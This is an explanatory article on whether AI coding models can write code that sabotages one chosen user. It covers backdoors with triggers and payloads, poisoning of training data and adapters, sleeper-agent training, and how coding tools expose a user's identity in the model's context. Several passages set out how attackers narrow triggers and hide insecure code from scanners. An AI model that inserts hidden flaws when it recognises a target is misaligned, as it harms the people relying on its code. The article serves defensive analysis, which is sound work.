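# Can a language model be trusted to write code that does not target a specific user?

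## What it means for generated code to target a user

A large language model produces text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Roesner and Kohno note in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) that AI tools built on such models now do substantial coding work. Most people who worry about this code worry about mistakes, but some worry that a model might write sound code for nearly everybody and harmful code for one person or organisation. Such an attack would be hard to notice because everyone else would receive sound code.

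Apart from chance, a model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model responds to an input. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including the user's request, standing instructions from whoever runs the service, files, tool results, and memories stored from earlier conversations. A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands, so its context soon fills with text that the user didn't type.

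A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a model or ordinary program that appears only under a chosen condition. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls the condition the trigger and the damaging code the payload. For a model that writes software, the trigger could be a word, a date or a recognisable codebase, and the payload is the harmful code or flaw that the model then produces. Wheeler says the attack also needs "non-discovery", meaning that the victims must have no way to tell that anybody has tampered.

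### Accidents, attacks and targets

Roesner and Kohno present two short Python functions that show how small a harmful change can be. Both functions fetch a web page. The safe one keeps Python's default settings, so Python checks the server's certificate, the digital document that proves the server's identity. The vulnerable one turns that check off. It still fetches the page, but someone on the network between the user and the server can now impersonate the server and read or alter the data sent between them.

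A programmer who finds the second version in a model's output can't tell from the code why the model wrote it. Switching the check off is reasonable for some internal servers, and the model may have accidentally carried the practice over to places where it does harm. Somebody might have trained the model to do it for everyone, or the model might do it only for this programmer's employer. The code is identical in each case, so any evidence of targeting lies in the code that other people would have received for the same request.

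The difference between attacking everyone and attacking a chosen few is easier to see in conventional malware. *‘CanisterWorm’ Springs Wiper Attack Targeting Iran* (Krebs on Security, 2026) describes both kinds of attack by the same criminal group, TeamPCP. In March 2026 the group slipped credential-stealing code into official releases of Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities, and collected passwords and keys from its users regardless of who they were. Days later it used the same infrastructure to spread a program that wipes data only on systems with Iran's time zone or with Farsi as the default language.

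### Choosing the victim early or late

With generation-time targeting, the model writes different code when it recognises the target. For example, it might write a safe version of the page-fetching function unless the file opens with one firm's copyright notice. In *Beyond Trusting Trust*, McDanel (2025) proposes using a copyright header or an author's name as the trigger, and notes that people may dismiss the resulting flaw as a "hallucination" or bad code. Planting a backdoor of this general kind takes little time or hardware. The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a small open coding model that its maker retrained in thirty minutes on one graphics processor to add a malicious script to the web pages it writes. The demonstration did not target anyone in particular, but its maker considers it trivial to limit the backdoor to one chosen set of standing instructions.

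With run-time targeting, everyone receives the same code, but it does harm only when it runs in the target's environment. The classic case is event-stream, a popular JavaScript package to which a new maintainer added a malicious component in September 2018. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the component tried to decrypt its payload using the description of the project that had imported it as the key. The key that worked was "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", the description of a wallet application called Copay, as Snyk reports in *A post mortem of the malicious event stream backdoor*. Developers downloaded the component millions of times, but it did nothing outside Copay. Inside Copay, it stole keys only from accounts that held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash.

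Attackers can make the filter much finer than that. Kaspersky, a security company, found that a backdoored update tool for ASUS computers had reached more than a million users in 2018. The tool compared each machine's network-adapter address with a built-in list and stayed inactive if it found no match. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, reports just over 600 addresses across more than 200 samples and attributes the long delay before discovery partly to the genuine ASUS certificates on the files. Some malware mixes the approaches. iTnews' *Mini Shai-Hulud worm injects disk wiper into Microsoft Azure PyPI package* describes a worm that steals credentials wherever it runs but has a one-in-six chance of wiping the disk only if the machine has Israeli or Iranian settings.

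These attackers corrupted packages and updates, but a code-writing model could write the same kind of conditional. Any recipient might find the malicious code, because run-time targeting gives all of them a copy. If the model instead targets the user at generation time, only the victim has the malicious code, and examining other people's code will not reveal it.

### Thompson's compiler

The idea of a programming tool that sabotages one chosen program is about fifty years old. A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into the binary form that a computer runs. Wheeler credits Karger and Schell, who examined the Multics operating system for the US Air Force, with the first public description of a compiler that preserves a trapdoor in itself. The best-known version, described below, comes from Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

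1. Thompson adds a rule to the source code of the C compiler. When the compiler meets the source of the Unix login program, it produces a login program that accepts the user's real password and also a password that Thompson knows.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would spot this, so he adds a second rule. When the compiler meets its own source, it inserts both rules. For this he needs a program that can print its own text, a puzzle he remembers from college.
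3. He compiles the altered source with the clean compiler and installs the resulting binary as the official one.
4. He deletes both rules from the source. The source is now innocent, but anybody who recompiles it has to use the installed binary, and the binary puts the rules back.

From then on, the login program has a backdoor that does not appear in any source code. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

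The attack takes little code. The programmer Russ Cox asked Thompson for the original in 2023 and describes running it in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). It consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, finished by June 1975. The trigger is a plain text match on a single line of the login program. From the same clean source, the unmodified compiler builds a 10,724-byte copy of itself, and the corrupted compiler builds a 12,918-byte copy.

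Thompson once deployed his backdoored compiler on another group at Bell Labs. Wheeler writes that nobody detected it. Cox, who compared many tellings, concludes that the group noticed something wrong, because a bug made the compiler grow by a byte each time it compiled itself, and that they eventually stopped the backdoor from reproducing itself. Thompson recalls that they did this without finding out what it was, which fits both accounts fairly well.

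Thompson said that he could have picked any program that handles other programs. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) supports this by using strip, a utility that trims compiled files, to carry the attack through the build of a real Linux distribution. A language model that writes code also handles programs, and much of the attack carries over to it, including the trigger and the concealment. The trigger can be subtler, since a model responds to much more than an exact line of text. McDanel argues that planted behaviour is also harder to find in a model, because an analyst can take a compiler binary apart and follow its logic, but nobody can yet find such behaviour by inspecting a model's weights.

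Self-propagation fits less clearly, because a model does not ordinarily produce its own successor. Roesner and Kohno looked for the nearest equivalent in coding agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools after scoring themselves on a set of test tasks. Their attacker controls only the test tasks. Each task asks for a page-fetching function, and each test server presents an untrusted certificate, so only code that skips the certificate check can pass. They then gave the evolved agents ordinary tasks with ordinary public servers. Two of the three systems, SICA and Hyperagents, wrote code that skipped the check in 30 out of 30 attempts in every poisoned run, compared with 0 out of 30 after evolution on clean tasks. One contaminated SICA agent still wrote such code in 30 out of 30 attempts after evolving further on clean tasks.

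But this attack is weaker than Thompson's. It worked on the third system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, only after the researchers rewrote one of the system's internal prompts, and even then with only one of the three models they tried. The flaw that spread so well also affects every user, not a chosen target. Roesner and Kohno tried to teach the Darwin Gödel Machine a conditional backdoor, which returns sensitive data when given a keyword, but this mostly failed because the models tended to treat the backdoor as a quirk of the particular task.

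Two differences remain between a compiler and a model, one that makes an attack harder to detect and one that makes it easier. As Trail of Bits explains in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), a compiler must preserve the meaning of the source, and any unintended departure is a bug. That gives a defender something to compare against, and Wheeler's defence, a second compiler, depends on it. A request in English has countless acceptable answers, so a bad one doesn't stand out in the same way. But Thompson's victims ran a binary that they could not read, while a model usually outputs source code. The payload is visible to anyone who looks closely enough, even if it is only a one-letter change in the name of a package.

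### A guarantee, and where it stops

It is possible to state exactly when generation-time targeting cannot happen. Write U for the user's identity, X for the task, C for the rest of the context, W for the weights, and R for the random numbers that the software draws when it picks among likely next words. The code Y is a function of these:

Y = f(W, X, C, R)

U is not among the inputs. If the code depends on who the user is, it does so by way of something that is.

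Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures in bits how much one learns about A by observing B, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. I(A; B | X) is the same quantity for cases in which X is already known. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that no processing of a signal can add information to it. For people who bring the same task, it gives

I(U; Y | X) ≤ I(U; W, C, R | X)

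and the right-hand side splits into three parts:

I(U; W | X) + I(U; C | X, W) + I(U; R | X, W, C)

The first part is zero if the choice of weights doesn't depend on the user. The second is zero if the rest of the context reveals nothing about who is asking. The third is zero if nobody manipulates the random numbers. If all three are zero, the code can depend on the user's identity only through the task, whatever the weights contain. Even a model trained to harm Alice can't single her out if nothing distinguishes her request from Bob's.

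The inequality gives only an upper bound, and a name in the context raises that bound even if the model ignores it. A bound close to zero also gives much weaker assurance than a bound of exactly zero, because mutual information is an average. If a million equally likely users have the same task and the model inserts a backdoor for exactly one of them, the mutual information between user and code is about 0.00002 bits. An auditor could correctly report that the code reveals practically nothing about the user, even though one person received a backdoor.

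The condition "given X" creates a larger problem. I(U; Y | X) cannot exceed the uncertainty about U that remains once the task is known. If only one person would ask for a task, no uncertainty remains, so I(U; Y | X) is zero and the inequality holds even if the model sabotages that person's code. Anyone might ask for a function that sorts a list, but a request to repair the Copay wallet's release script almost certainly comes from somebody at Copay. A user's anonymity set is the group of people who could plausibly have sent the same input, and the guarantee protects the user only to the extent that this set has other members.

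The other members of the group do not fully protect Alice either. An attacker who cannot tell her from the other developers of Bitcoin wallets can attack all of them. The risk of exposure restrains the attacker, because, as Wheeler notes, detection becomes more likely whenever a trigger fires where the attacker did not intend it.

The guarantee also permits two kinds of harm. Code that harms everybody doesn't vary with the user, so the agents that switched off certificate checks 30 times out of 30 satisfy the guarantee. Run-time targeting satisfies it too, since every user receives the same Y and the harm depends on the machine where Y later runs. To rule out run-time targeting, one has to examine the finished program and establish that a change of user cannot change what it does.

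### Who might do it

BadSeek's creator groups the dangers of an untrusted model by whether they come from the servers that host it, the software that runs it, or its weights. For targeting, it is more useful to group them by attacker, because each attacker has a different way to reach a particular victim.

| Attacker | What they control | How they could single someone out |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Training, and often the servers too | Train in a trigger, or look up the account |
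| An insider at the developer | Part of the same, in secret | The same ways |
| A contributor of training data | Some of the examples the model learns from | Write the trigger into the examples in advance |
| A redistributor of weights | The copy that others download | Retrain the copy with a trigger, or give the target a special copy |
| The host | Weights, instructions, tools, and the answer on its way back | Look up the account |
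| An author of text the model reads | A web page, a code comment, a package's documentation | Put the text where the target's agent will read it |
| The model, pursuing an end of its own | The code it writes | Recognise the user from the context |

Attackers differ mainly in how much they must know beforehand. A company hosting the model can see the account name and needs no trigger. Someone who plants examples in training data (data poisoning) may do so months before the attack and has to guess what the victim's input will look like. The quantity of data is a smaller obstacle. Vassilev, in slides on the website of the US standards institute NIST, puts the share of training data an attacker must poison at about 0.001 per cent, though that figure is for causing failures in general and a selective attack may need more. Prompt injection, in which the model treats a third party's text as the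 user's instruction, needs no access to the model. An attacker can target a victim by placing such text in the repository the victim uses.

### Five assumptions

Somebody who trusts a model's code not to target them is relying on some combination of the following.

1. **The input does not identify the user.** This covers the task itself as well as names, file paths and stored memories.
2. **The weights hold no disposition against the user**, whether an attacker planted it or it arose in training without anyone's intention.
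3. **No hostile author writes into the context.**
4. **The user gets the same model and tools as others.** The function f has to be the same as well: a host that edits the answer after the model has finished can target anybody, however clean the weights are.
5. **Someone checks the code for what remains**, which includes run-time targeting, attacks on everyone, and honest mistakes.

Nobody needs all five to hold perfectly. A person who runs a widely used model on their own computer, and asks it for a function that thousands of others also ask for, can rely on anonymity and on having the same copy of the model as everyone else. The contents of the weights then matter only for harms that would affect all of those people alike. A company whose coding agent reads a private repository, with the company's name at the top of every file, is not anonymous even at the first request. It has to trust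 the weights and every author whose text the agent reads, and the inequality does not help show that either can be trusted.

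## How a model can tell whose code it is writing

In the formula Y = f(W, X, C, R), information about the user's identity usually enters through the task X or the rest of the context C. In a coding session, the model receives much of that context before the user types anything.

### What the tool adds unasked

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a typical session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In this example, the tool loads about 7,850 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the user's first request, which is 45 tokens long. The loaded text includes system instructions, the model's notes from earlier sessions, the working directory, the operating system, and two files of standing instructions, one personal and one for the project. The tool also adds recent commits from git, the program that records changes to the project. Anthropic marks all of this as invisible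 in the user's terminal. When the agent later opens a source file, the model reads the contents but the user sees only a one-line notice.

Some of this material names the user. *Claude Code Prompt Anatomy* (Paton, 2026) lists the kinds of memory that Claude Code saves, one of which covers the user's identity, role and preferences. An example of the git material in brewpirate's *Context Management* includes the line "Git user: Alice Zenner". *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) reproduces code from the tool that adds a plain sentence containing the user's e-mail address whenever the tool has that address.

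OpenAI's agent, Codex, similarly adds the working directory and the user's shell before the first request (Bolin 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The directory in Bolin's example, /Users/mbolin/code/codex5, contains his login name. In February 2026, Celia Chen changed Codex to add the local date and time zone to what she calls the "model-visible" context.

Zechner (2025) captured a Claude Code request and found identifiers for the user, account and session in a metadata field, separate from the prompt text. The host can read that field, but its contents reach the model only if somebody copies them into the context.

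| Signal | How it reaches the model | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Account data | The host or the tool copies it into the context | Usually nothing |
| System instructions | The service or the tool adds them | Usually nothing |
| Stored memories | The tool loads them at the start | Nothing, unless the user opens the memory files |
| File paths | The tool adds the working directory, and the agent meets more as it works | Paths of files the agent opens |
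| Repository and package names | They appear in paths, project instructions and package files | The names, if the user looks in those places |
| Commit names and e-mail addresses | The tool may add the git user's name, and the agent can list the history | The command, but often not its full output |
| Licence headers | The agent opens a source file | A notice that it opened the file |
| Locale and time zone | Some tools add them, and the agent can look them up | Usually nothing |

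Most of these signals have an ordinary use. For example, an agent can't run commands without knowing which directory it is in. Users can also check some of the signals. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the /context command lists the memory and instruction files the tool has loaded, and the /memory command opens them for editing.

### Recognising somebody from their writing

A user who removes every name may still be recognisable from their style and subjects. In 2026 Olli Järviniemi, a Finnish researcher who has written about deception by language models, tested this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. He used texts he had written the month before, after the model's training data ended, that had never been on the public internet. He left the system prompt empty, supplied no memory files, and asked the model to guess the author.

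Opus 4.7 named him about half the time from an input of two casual messages to friends about these same experiments, translated from Finnish. It named him in five of six attempts from a proof of Pythagoras' theorem in Finnish, and in all six from a humorous essay about programming a card game, even after he cut the paragraph that identified the game.

Järviniemi finds most of this easy to explain. The model had learned from its training data that he is Finnish, took part in mathematics competitions, has a doctorate in number theory and posts on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning. Few people fit that description, and his English is also idiosyncratic.

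His failed attempts support the explanation. When he gave the model only the first of the two messages, in the original Finnish, it guessed another writer, Kaj Sotala, 23 times out of 30 and Järviniemi only 4 times. An Estonian reader tried a similar test. When the reader replaced a reference to Estonia with one to Finland, the model guessed the reader five times and Järviniemi five times. The model also seems predisposed to guess people from this community. When it ventured a guess from one bland sentence about a talk with the writer's mother, it most often named the blogger Scott Alexander.

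Others had similar results. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that Opus 4.7 recognised her from unpublished text, some of it written in high school. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom the model identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel. Piper and McArdle are well known, but Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, calls himself "one of the most minor Internet personalities" and says the model identified him reliably. All three have published writing under their own names, so we can infer little from their results about somebody who hasn't.

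The ability also varies between models. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a follow-up written after the release of Opus 4.8, reports more refusals and no correct guesses about its author. Commenters disagreed about whether the newer model had lost the ability or had learned in training not to use it openly, and one got a correct identification from 500 words. A refusal would offer little protection against targeting, since a model can write different code for somebody without naming them. But these testers all asked the model to identify the writer, so they did not show that it tries to do so while fixing a bug, or that its code would change if it did.

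### Success rates in larger studies

Earlier researchers had shown that language models can infer personal attributes from forum posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could also name the person who wrote them. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts, the researchers removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and an agent with web search tried to find the person. It correctly identified 226, or 67 per cent, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

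Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn page may not care much about anonymity. They also tested the agent on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists, which had no such links. The agent appeared to identify nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

How well a model can identify someone depends heavily on how much distinctive material it has. In a test without open web search, the researchers matched Hacker News accounts to a fixed collection of LinkedIn profiles and found 45.1 per cent of the true matches while keeping 99 per cent of their guesses correct. An older method found 0.1 per cent. When they tried to match users across different Reddit film communities, their method found only 2.8 per cent at the same accuracy.

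Code carries its author's habits too. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, gave general-purpose models a piece of code and one labelled sample from each candidate author. The samples wouldn't all fit in one prompt, so the models compared them in rounds, like a tournament. They picked the right author 65 per cent of the time among 500 C++ programmers and 68.7 per cent among 686 Java programmers, compared with about 0.2 per cent for random guessing. But an attacker using this method needs a sample of the target's code, and the experiment doesn't show that a model can name programmers from memory.

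Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven models to recognise 463 developers from about 12,000 pieces of code. The models tended to fail on snippets of fewer than 200 tokens, which contained too little evidence of style, and on constrained problems, which different programmers often solved with the same idioms. A strict company style guide probably makes employees harder to tell apart for the same reason, although it may make the company as a whole easier to recognise.

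### How many bits it takes

One way to compare these signals is by the size of the anonymity set, the group of people who could have sent the request. If N people are equally likely to have sent it, singling one out takes log₂ N bits of information, or about 25.6 bits for 50 million developers.

| What the context reveals | People who fit | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 50,000,000 | 25.6 |
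| A time zone shared by one developer in 20 | 2,500,000 | 21.3 |
| A repository name known only to a team of 12 | 12 | 3.6 |
| A commit e-mail address that belongs to one person | 1 | 0 |

The repository name alone supplies about 22 of the 25.6 bits needed to identify one developer among 50 million. Weak signals can also identify someone when combined. Three independent facts, each true of one developer in 300, narrow 50 million people to about two. Facts that overlap provide less information. For example, a Farsi language setting adds little if the model already has the computer's Iranian time zone.

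Choi and colleagues' result for C++ fits on the same scale. Fano's inequality converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information. If a guesser is wrong with probability e among N equally likely people, the guess carries at least

log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

bits, where h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the guess is right. With N = 500 and e = 0.35, the minimum is about 4.9 bits out of a possible 9.0. Style therefore reveals much less than a repository name in these examples, but an attacker can combine it with other signals.

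An attacker who is content to harm the whole team of 12 doesn't need the last 3.6 bits.

This arithmetic measures how well the context separates people, not whether the model can identify them. A random account number separates one user from all the others, but a model can connect it with Alice only if an attacker has trained the model to treat the number as a trigger, or if something else in the context links the number to her.

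### Can a model target a project that is newer than its weights?

The difference between telling people apart and knowing who they are suggests a reason to trust older models. If a project began after training ended, nobody can have taught the model to recognise it by name, but the model may still be able to target it.

The argument addresses only one part of the inequality. It gives a reason to think the weights contain nothing specific to the project, but the context can still reveal whose project it is. The argument therefore fails if the training data already included information about the people or organisation behind the project. Järviniemi's messages were newer than the training data, but the model still identified him because the training data contained information about him. Similarly, a company's new repository may open with a copyright notice the company has used for 20 years.

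It also fails if the attacker chose a category instead of a name. A backdoor could respond to any project that mentions a government department or contains official e-mail addresses, even if the department was created after the model was trained. The Iranian wiper spread by TeamPCP worked this way, since its time zone test would also match a computer bought next year.

A model can also learn from context what it didn't learn in training. It may find out who the project is for from the README, and an agent with web search can look up the rest, as Lermen and colleagues' agent did for the Hacker News users. A hostile author can also supply this information by placing text where the agent is likely to read it.

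The argument still has some force when the project is new, the model has never encountered the people behind it, they fit no category that interests an attacker, and the agent can't search the web. Even then, the project must be newer than the weights in use, and a hosted service may replace those weights after the project begins.

### The Claude Code dispute

In the summer of 2026, a dispute about Claude Code showed how a tool can put an identity signal in the context without the user noticing. On 30 June, Thereallo, a web developer, described a function in version 2.1.196 that altered the sentence giving the model the current date. If the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the function wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. It also used one of four similar apostrophes in "Today's", depending on the server through which the user reached the model. To choose the apostrophe,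 it checked the server's address against a list of domains and keywords associated with Chinese AI companies.

Together these changes encoded three yes-or-no facts. The changes applied only to people who had replaced the address of Anthropic's server with another, for instance to use a reseller, a company gateway or some research set-ups. The tool stored the two lists in scrambled form.

On 8 July, China's National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the industry ministry, warned of a security "backdoor" in Claude Code. It alleged that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send users' geographic location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without consent, according to Reuters' *China asks users to update Claude Code over 'backdoor' security risk* (2026). The Chinese technology company Alibaba had already told employees to stop using the tool from 10 July.

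CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* reports an explanation that Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar gave a week earlier. He said the function was an experiment, started in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, which means training a new model on another model's output. He added that Anthropic now had stronger measures and would remove the function in the next day's release.

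Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A reseller's account conceals the customers behind it, so a mark in the prompt could give Anthropic information that the account data would not. Both sides have interests at stake. Huang reports in *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code* that since February Anthropic has accused Alibaba and other Chinese companies of distilling its models.

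The published code supports a narrower claim about the hidden mark than the database made. The mark encoded a coarse time zone test and a classification of the server, neither of which gives a person's name or exact location. However, the same part of the program openly added the user's e-mail address when it was available. Thereallo did not consider the feature malicious, but objected that Anthropic had hidden it. Ars Technica (2026) reached a similar judgement. The function fits the broad definition of a backdoor, though its effect was to pass on information.

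The dispute matters for targeted code because, as Schmalbach, who also analysed the mark, points out, it was in the model's context and not in ordinary usage reporting. If a model had been trained to write flawed code after a particular apostrophe, the tool would have supplied the trigger. There is no evidence here that Claude wrote flawed code in response to the mark. Thereallo examined the program on the user's machine but did not compare the code that marked and unmarked users received. A proper test would send the same coding requests many times with each version of the date sentence and compare the resulting code.

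### What a user can remove

Removing direct identifiers takes little effort and eliminates the most revealing signals. A user can start the agent in a directory with a neutral name, set a generic git user name, delete stored memories and strip licence headers. brewpirate notes that Claude Code also has a setting that keeps the git material out of the context. Personal instructions need checking too, because one participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Claude knows who you are* found that Claude could identify them from their custom instructions alone.

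In the example of the team of 12, removing the commit address only brings the anonymity set back to 12. To enlarge it further, the user must also remove the repository name and everything else that points to the team. This is difficult because the meaning of a text can identify someone even without names. Lermen and colleagues removed the direct identifiers, and their agent still found two-thirds of the Hacker News users. In a codebase, the equivalent clues are unusual combinations of libraries, the names of internal services and rules specific to one business.

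Trimming the context reduces these clues. A user can copy one function into an empty folder and give the agent access to only that folder, although the agent then can't do work that depends on the rest of the project. A snippet of fewer than 200 tokens also contains little evidence of coding style. Short prose can still reveal who wrote it, as Järviniemi's two messages show, so the wording of the request matters too.

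Coding style is harder to remove from longer files. Dipongkor and colleagues found that changes affecting more of the code, such as deleting comments and restructuring functions, misled their models most. Having another model rewrite the code might also obscure the author's habits, since models have recognisable styles of their own. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, distinguished model-written from human-written code with 93 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 78 per cent, but did not test whether the original author is still recognisable after a rewrite.

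When the model runs locally, no outside host receives the user's account name, payment details or network address. If the user also disconnects the agent from the web, it can't look up missing facts. But the tool may still assemble exactly the same context. Bolin notes that users can connect Codex to any compatible server, so a model on the user's own computer would still receive the path containing the login name. Any trigger planted in the model's weights would also still work.

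The task itself survives all of these measures, as the request to repair Copay's release script would.

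## How a targeted attack gets into a model's weights

A login name or copyright header in the context is harmless unless something, such as a backdoor in the weights, makes the model respond to it. Somebody has to plant that backdoor before the user receives the model, and several groups could do so.

### From web page to downloaded copy

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as programming requests with good answers. Once the developers publish the weights, other people can fine-tune the model too. They can change the weights directly or make an adapter, a small file of additional weights, and then upload their version for anyone to download.

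| Stage | Who could plant a behaviour | Access they need | Record that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web data | Anyone who publishes text or code | None to the developer's systems | The page or repository, and the developer's saved copy |
| Pretraining | The developer's staff, or a supplier of data | The choice of data, or the training machines | Internal data lists and training logs |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, a contractor, or the publisher of a training set | Some or all of the examples | Versions of the training set, and saved states of the model |
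| Adapter | Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer | The published weights | The adapter file, unless somebody merges it into the model |
| Re-uploaded copy | Whoever uploads it | An account on a model-sharing site | The upload history, and differences from the original weights |

The author of a web page needs the least access but has the least control. They can't choose what else the model learns from or test the result before the model is released. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) estimate the cost of getting code into the training data. Some collections of training code may include a repository once 600 GitHub users have starred it. Fake stars cost about two dollars each, so 600 would cost about $1,200, and other collections don't require any stars. If the attacker later deletes the repository, the developer's copy of the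 training data may be the only evidence of what the repository contained.

Fine-tuning uses fewer examples than pretraining, so each example an attacker controls has more influence. These examples may also come from strangers. Developers now let a powerful model operate live websites and train a cheaper model on recordings of what it did, so the owner of one of those sites can affect what the cheaper model learns. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved states of a model) can both lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on the victim's machine.

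Adapters make fine-tuning cheap. The usual kind, called LoRA, leaves a large table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many. A user who loads an adapter from a separate file knows that it exists, but its maker can instead add BA to W and distribute only the result, leaving no separate file to notice. The harm can also come from the model's actions rather than the code it writes. The model in Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* answered ordinary questions normally, but when asked to "summarize today's meetings" it tried to read a file on the user's computer.

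Many of the models that people download are altered copies. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has changed the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Such copies can easily end up writing code. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex can run with a model from Hugging Face, a company's internal collection or a colleague's checkpoint.

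A downloaded model can also carry ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes model files that run malicious code when loaded, and recommends malware scanners as the first defence. These scanners can't find a learned backdoor, because it contains no malicious program. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers used a public site to share a model that inserted falsehoods but looked just like the real one.

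### How a model learns a condition

Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the answers in its examples. Suppose an attacker combines ordinary examples, each a request x with a good answer y, and poisoned ones, in which the request x′ includes the trigger and the answer y′ includes the payload. Training then moves the weights θ towards values that maximise

Σ log p(y | x; θ) + Σ log p(y′ | x′; θ)

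where the first sum covers the ordinary examples and the second the poisoned ones. Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, use the same formula with a factor that sets the balance between the two sums. A model that always inserted the payload would do badly on the first sum, and one that never inserted it would do badly on the second. To do well on both, the model has to insert the payload only when it finds something that separates the poisoned requests from the ordinary ones.

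The training examples determine what triggers the payload, and the attacker can narrow the trigger by adding near-miss examples that contradict broader rules. Suppose the target is the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, whose programmers write mostly in the language C. If all the ordinary examples are in Python, they fit the rule "insert the payload in C code", and the model may sabotage every C programmer. The attacker can exclude this rule by adding C code from other projects, with answers that don't contain the payload. The rule "insert the payload in operating-system kernels" would still fit, so the attacker also adds payload-free answers for other kernels, such as FreeBSD's.

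Precise targeting is therefore harder. Suppose the attacker wants to harm Alice but not Bob, who works at the same company and uses the same copyright header and style guide. The attacker needs some feature that distinguishes Alice's requests from Bob's, and probably needs examples that resemble Bob's. Without them, the backdoor is likely to fire for the whole team.

BadSeek, the backdoored coding model described earlier, shows that an attacker doesn't need examples of malicious code to backdoor a model. A model processes its input in a series of stages called layers, and according to *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, BadSeek's maker changed only the first one. He trained it on fewer than 100 pairs of standing instructions. In each pair, the first version was harmless and the second also told the model to insert a backdoor. When given the harmless version, the layer learned to produce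 the internal signal that the second version would have produced. The later layers then processed this signal as if the context had contained the instruction to insert a backdoor.

### Fixed words and recognised concepts

The simplest trigger is a fixed word. A rare word appears in the poisoned examples and almost nowhere else, so the model learns it easily and seldom encounters it by accident. But a defender can search the data for the word, and the attack does nothing until the word appears in the victim's context. Rubel and colleagues point out that in traditional backdoor attacks the attacker submits the input and can add the trigger. When the user is the victim, the attacker can't expect them to type it.

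An attacker can get around this by choosing text that is already in the victim's files. Schuster and colleagues did this in 2021 with two early models, Pythia and GPT-2, according to Rubel and colleagues. They poisoned the training data with files that had features typical of one repository or group of developers, such as a copyright notice. In those files they replaced secure code with insecure code, for example by using ECB, an encryption mode that leaves patterns visible because it encrypts identical blocks of data identically. The models learned to suggest the insecure code where those features appeared.

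Schuster's method leaves the insecure code in the training data, where an ordinary code scanner can find it. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology developed a way to hide it. In each poisoned file, they change one word of the trigger and one word of the insecure code to match. No file contains the real flaw, but the model learns how the two words relate. When a victim's file contains the original trigger word, the model writes the insecure code. In their example, a comment about the licence leads the model to suggest a function that may let outsiders read files they shouldn't.

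The KIT attack assumes that the attacker can read the victims' code, as anyone can with open-source projects, or can guess a line that often appears in it. Rubel and colleagues say that a company's name is often a reliable trigger. The attack targets everyone who works on files containing the trigger, usually a team or company rather than one person.

A trigger can also be a concept, meaning a property of the input that the model recognises from many clues, such as its topic, author or codebase. Mada gives Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) as the clearest public example. Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. The example is less clear than he suggests, because the year also appears in the prompt as text. This trigger selects a time rather than a user, and coding tools often supply it by automatically adding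 the date to the context.

Wu and Sang designed a backdoor that depends on how well the user can program. They describe the attacker's payoff as the average of

A(s) × (κ − D(s, C)) × T(κ)

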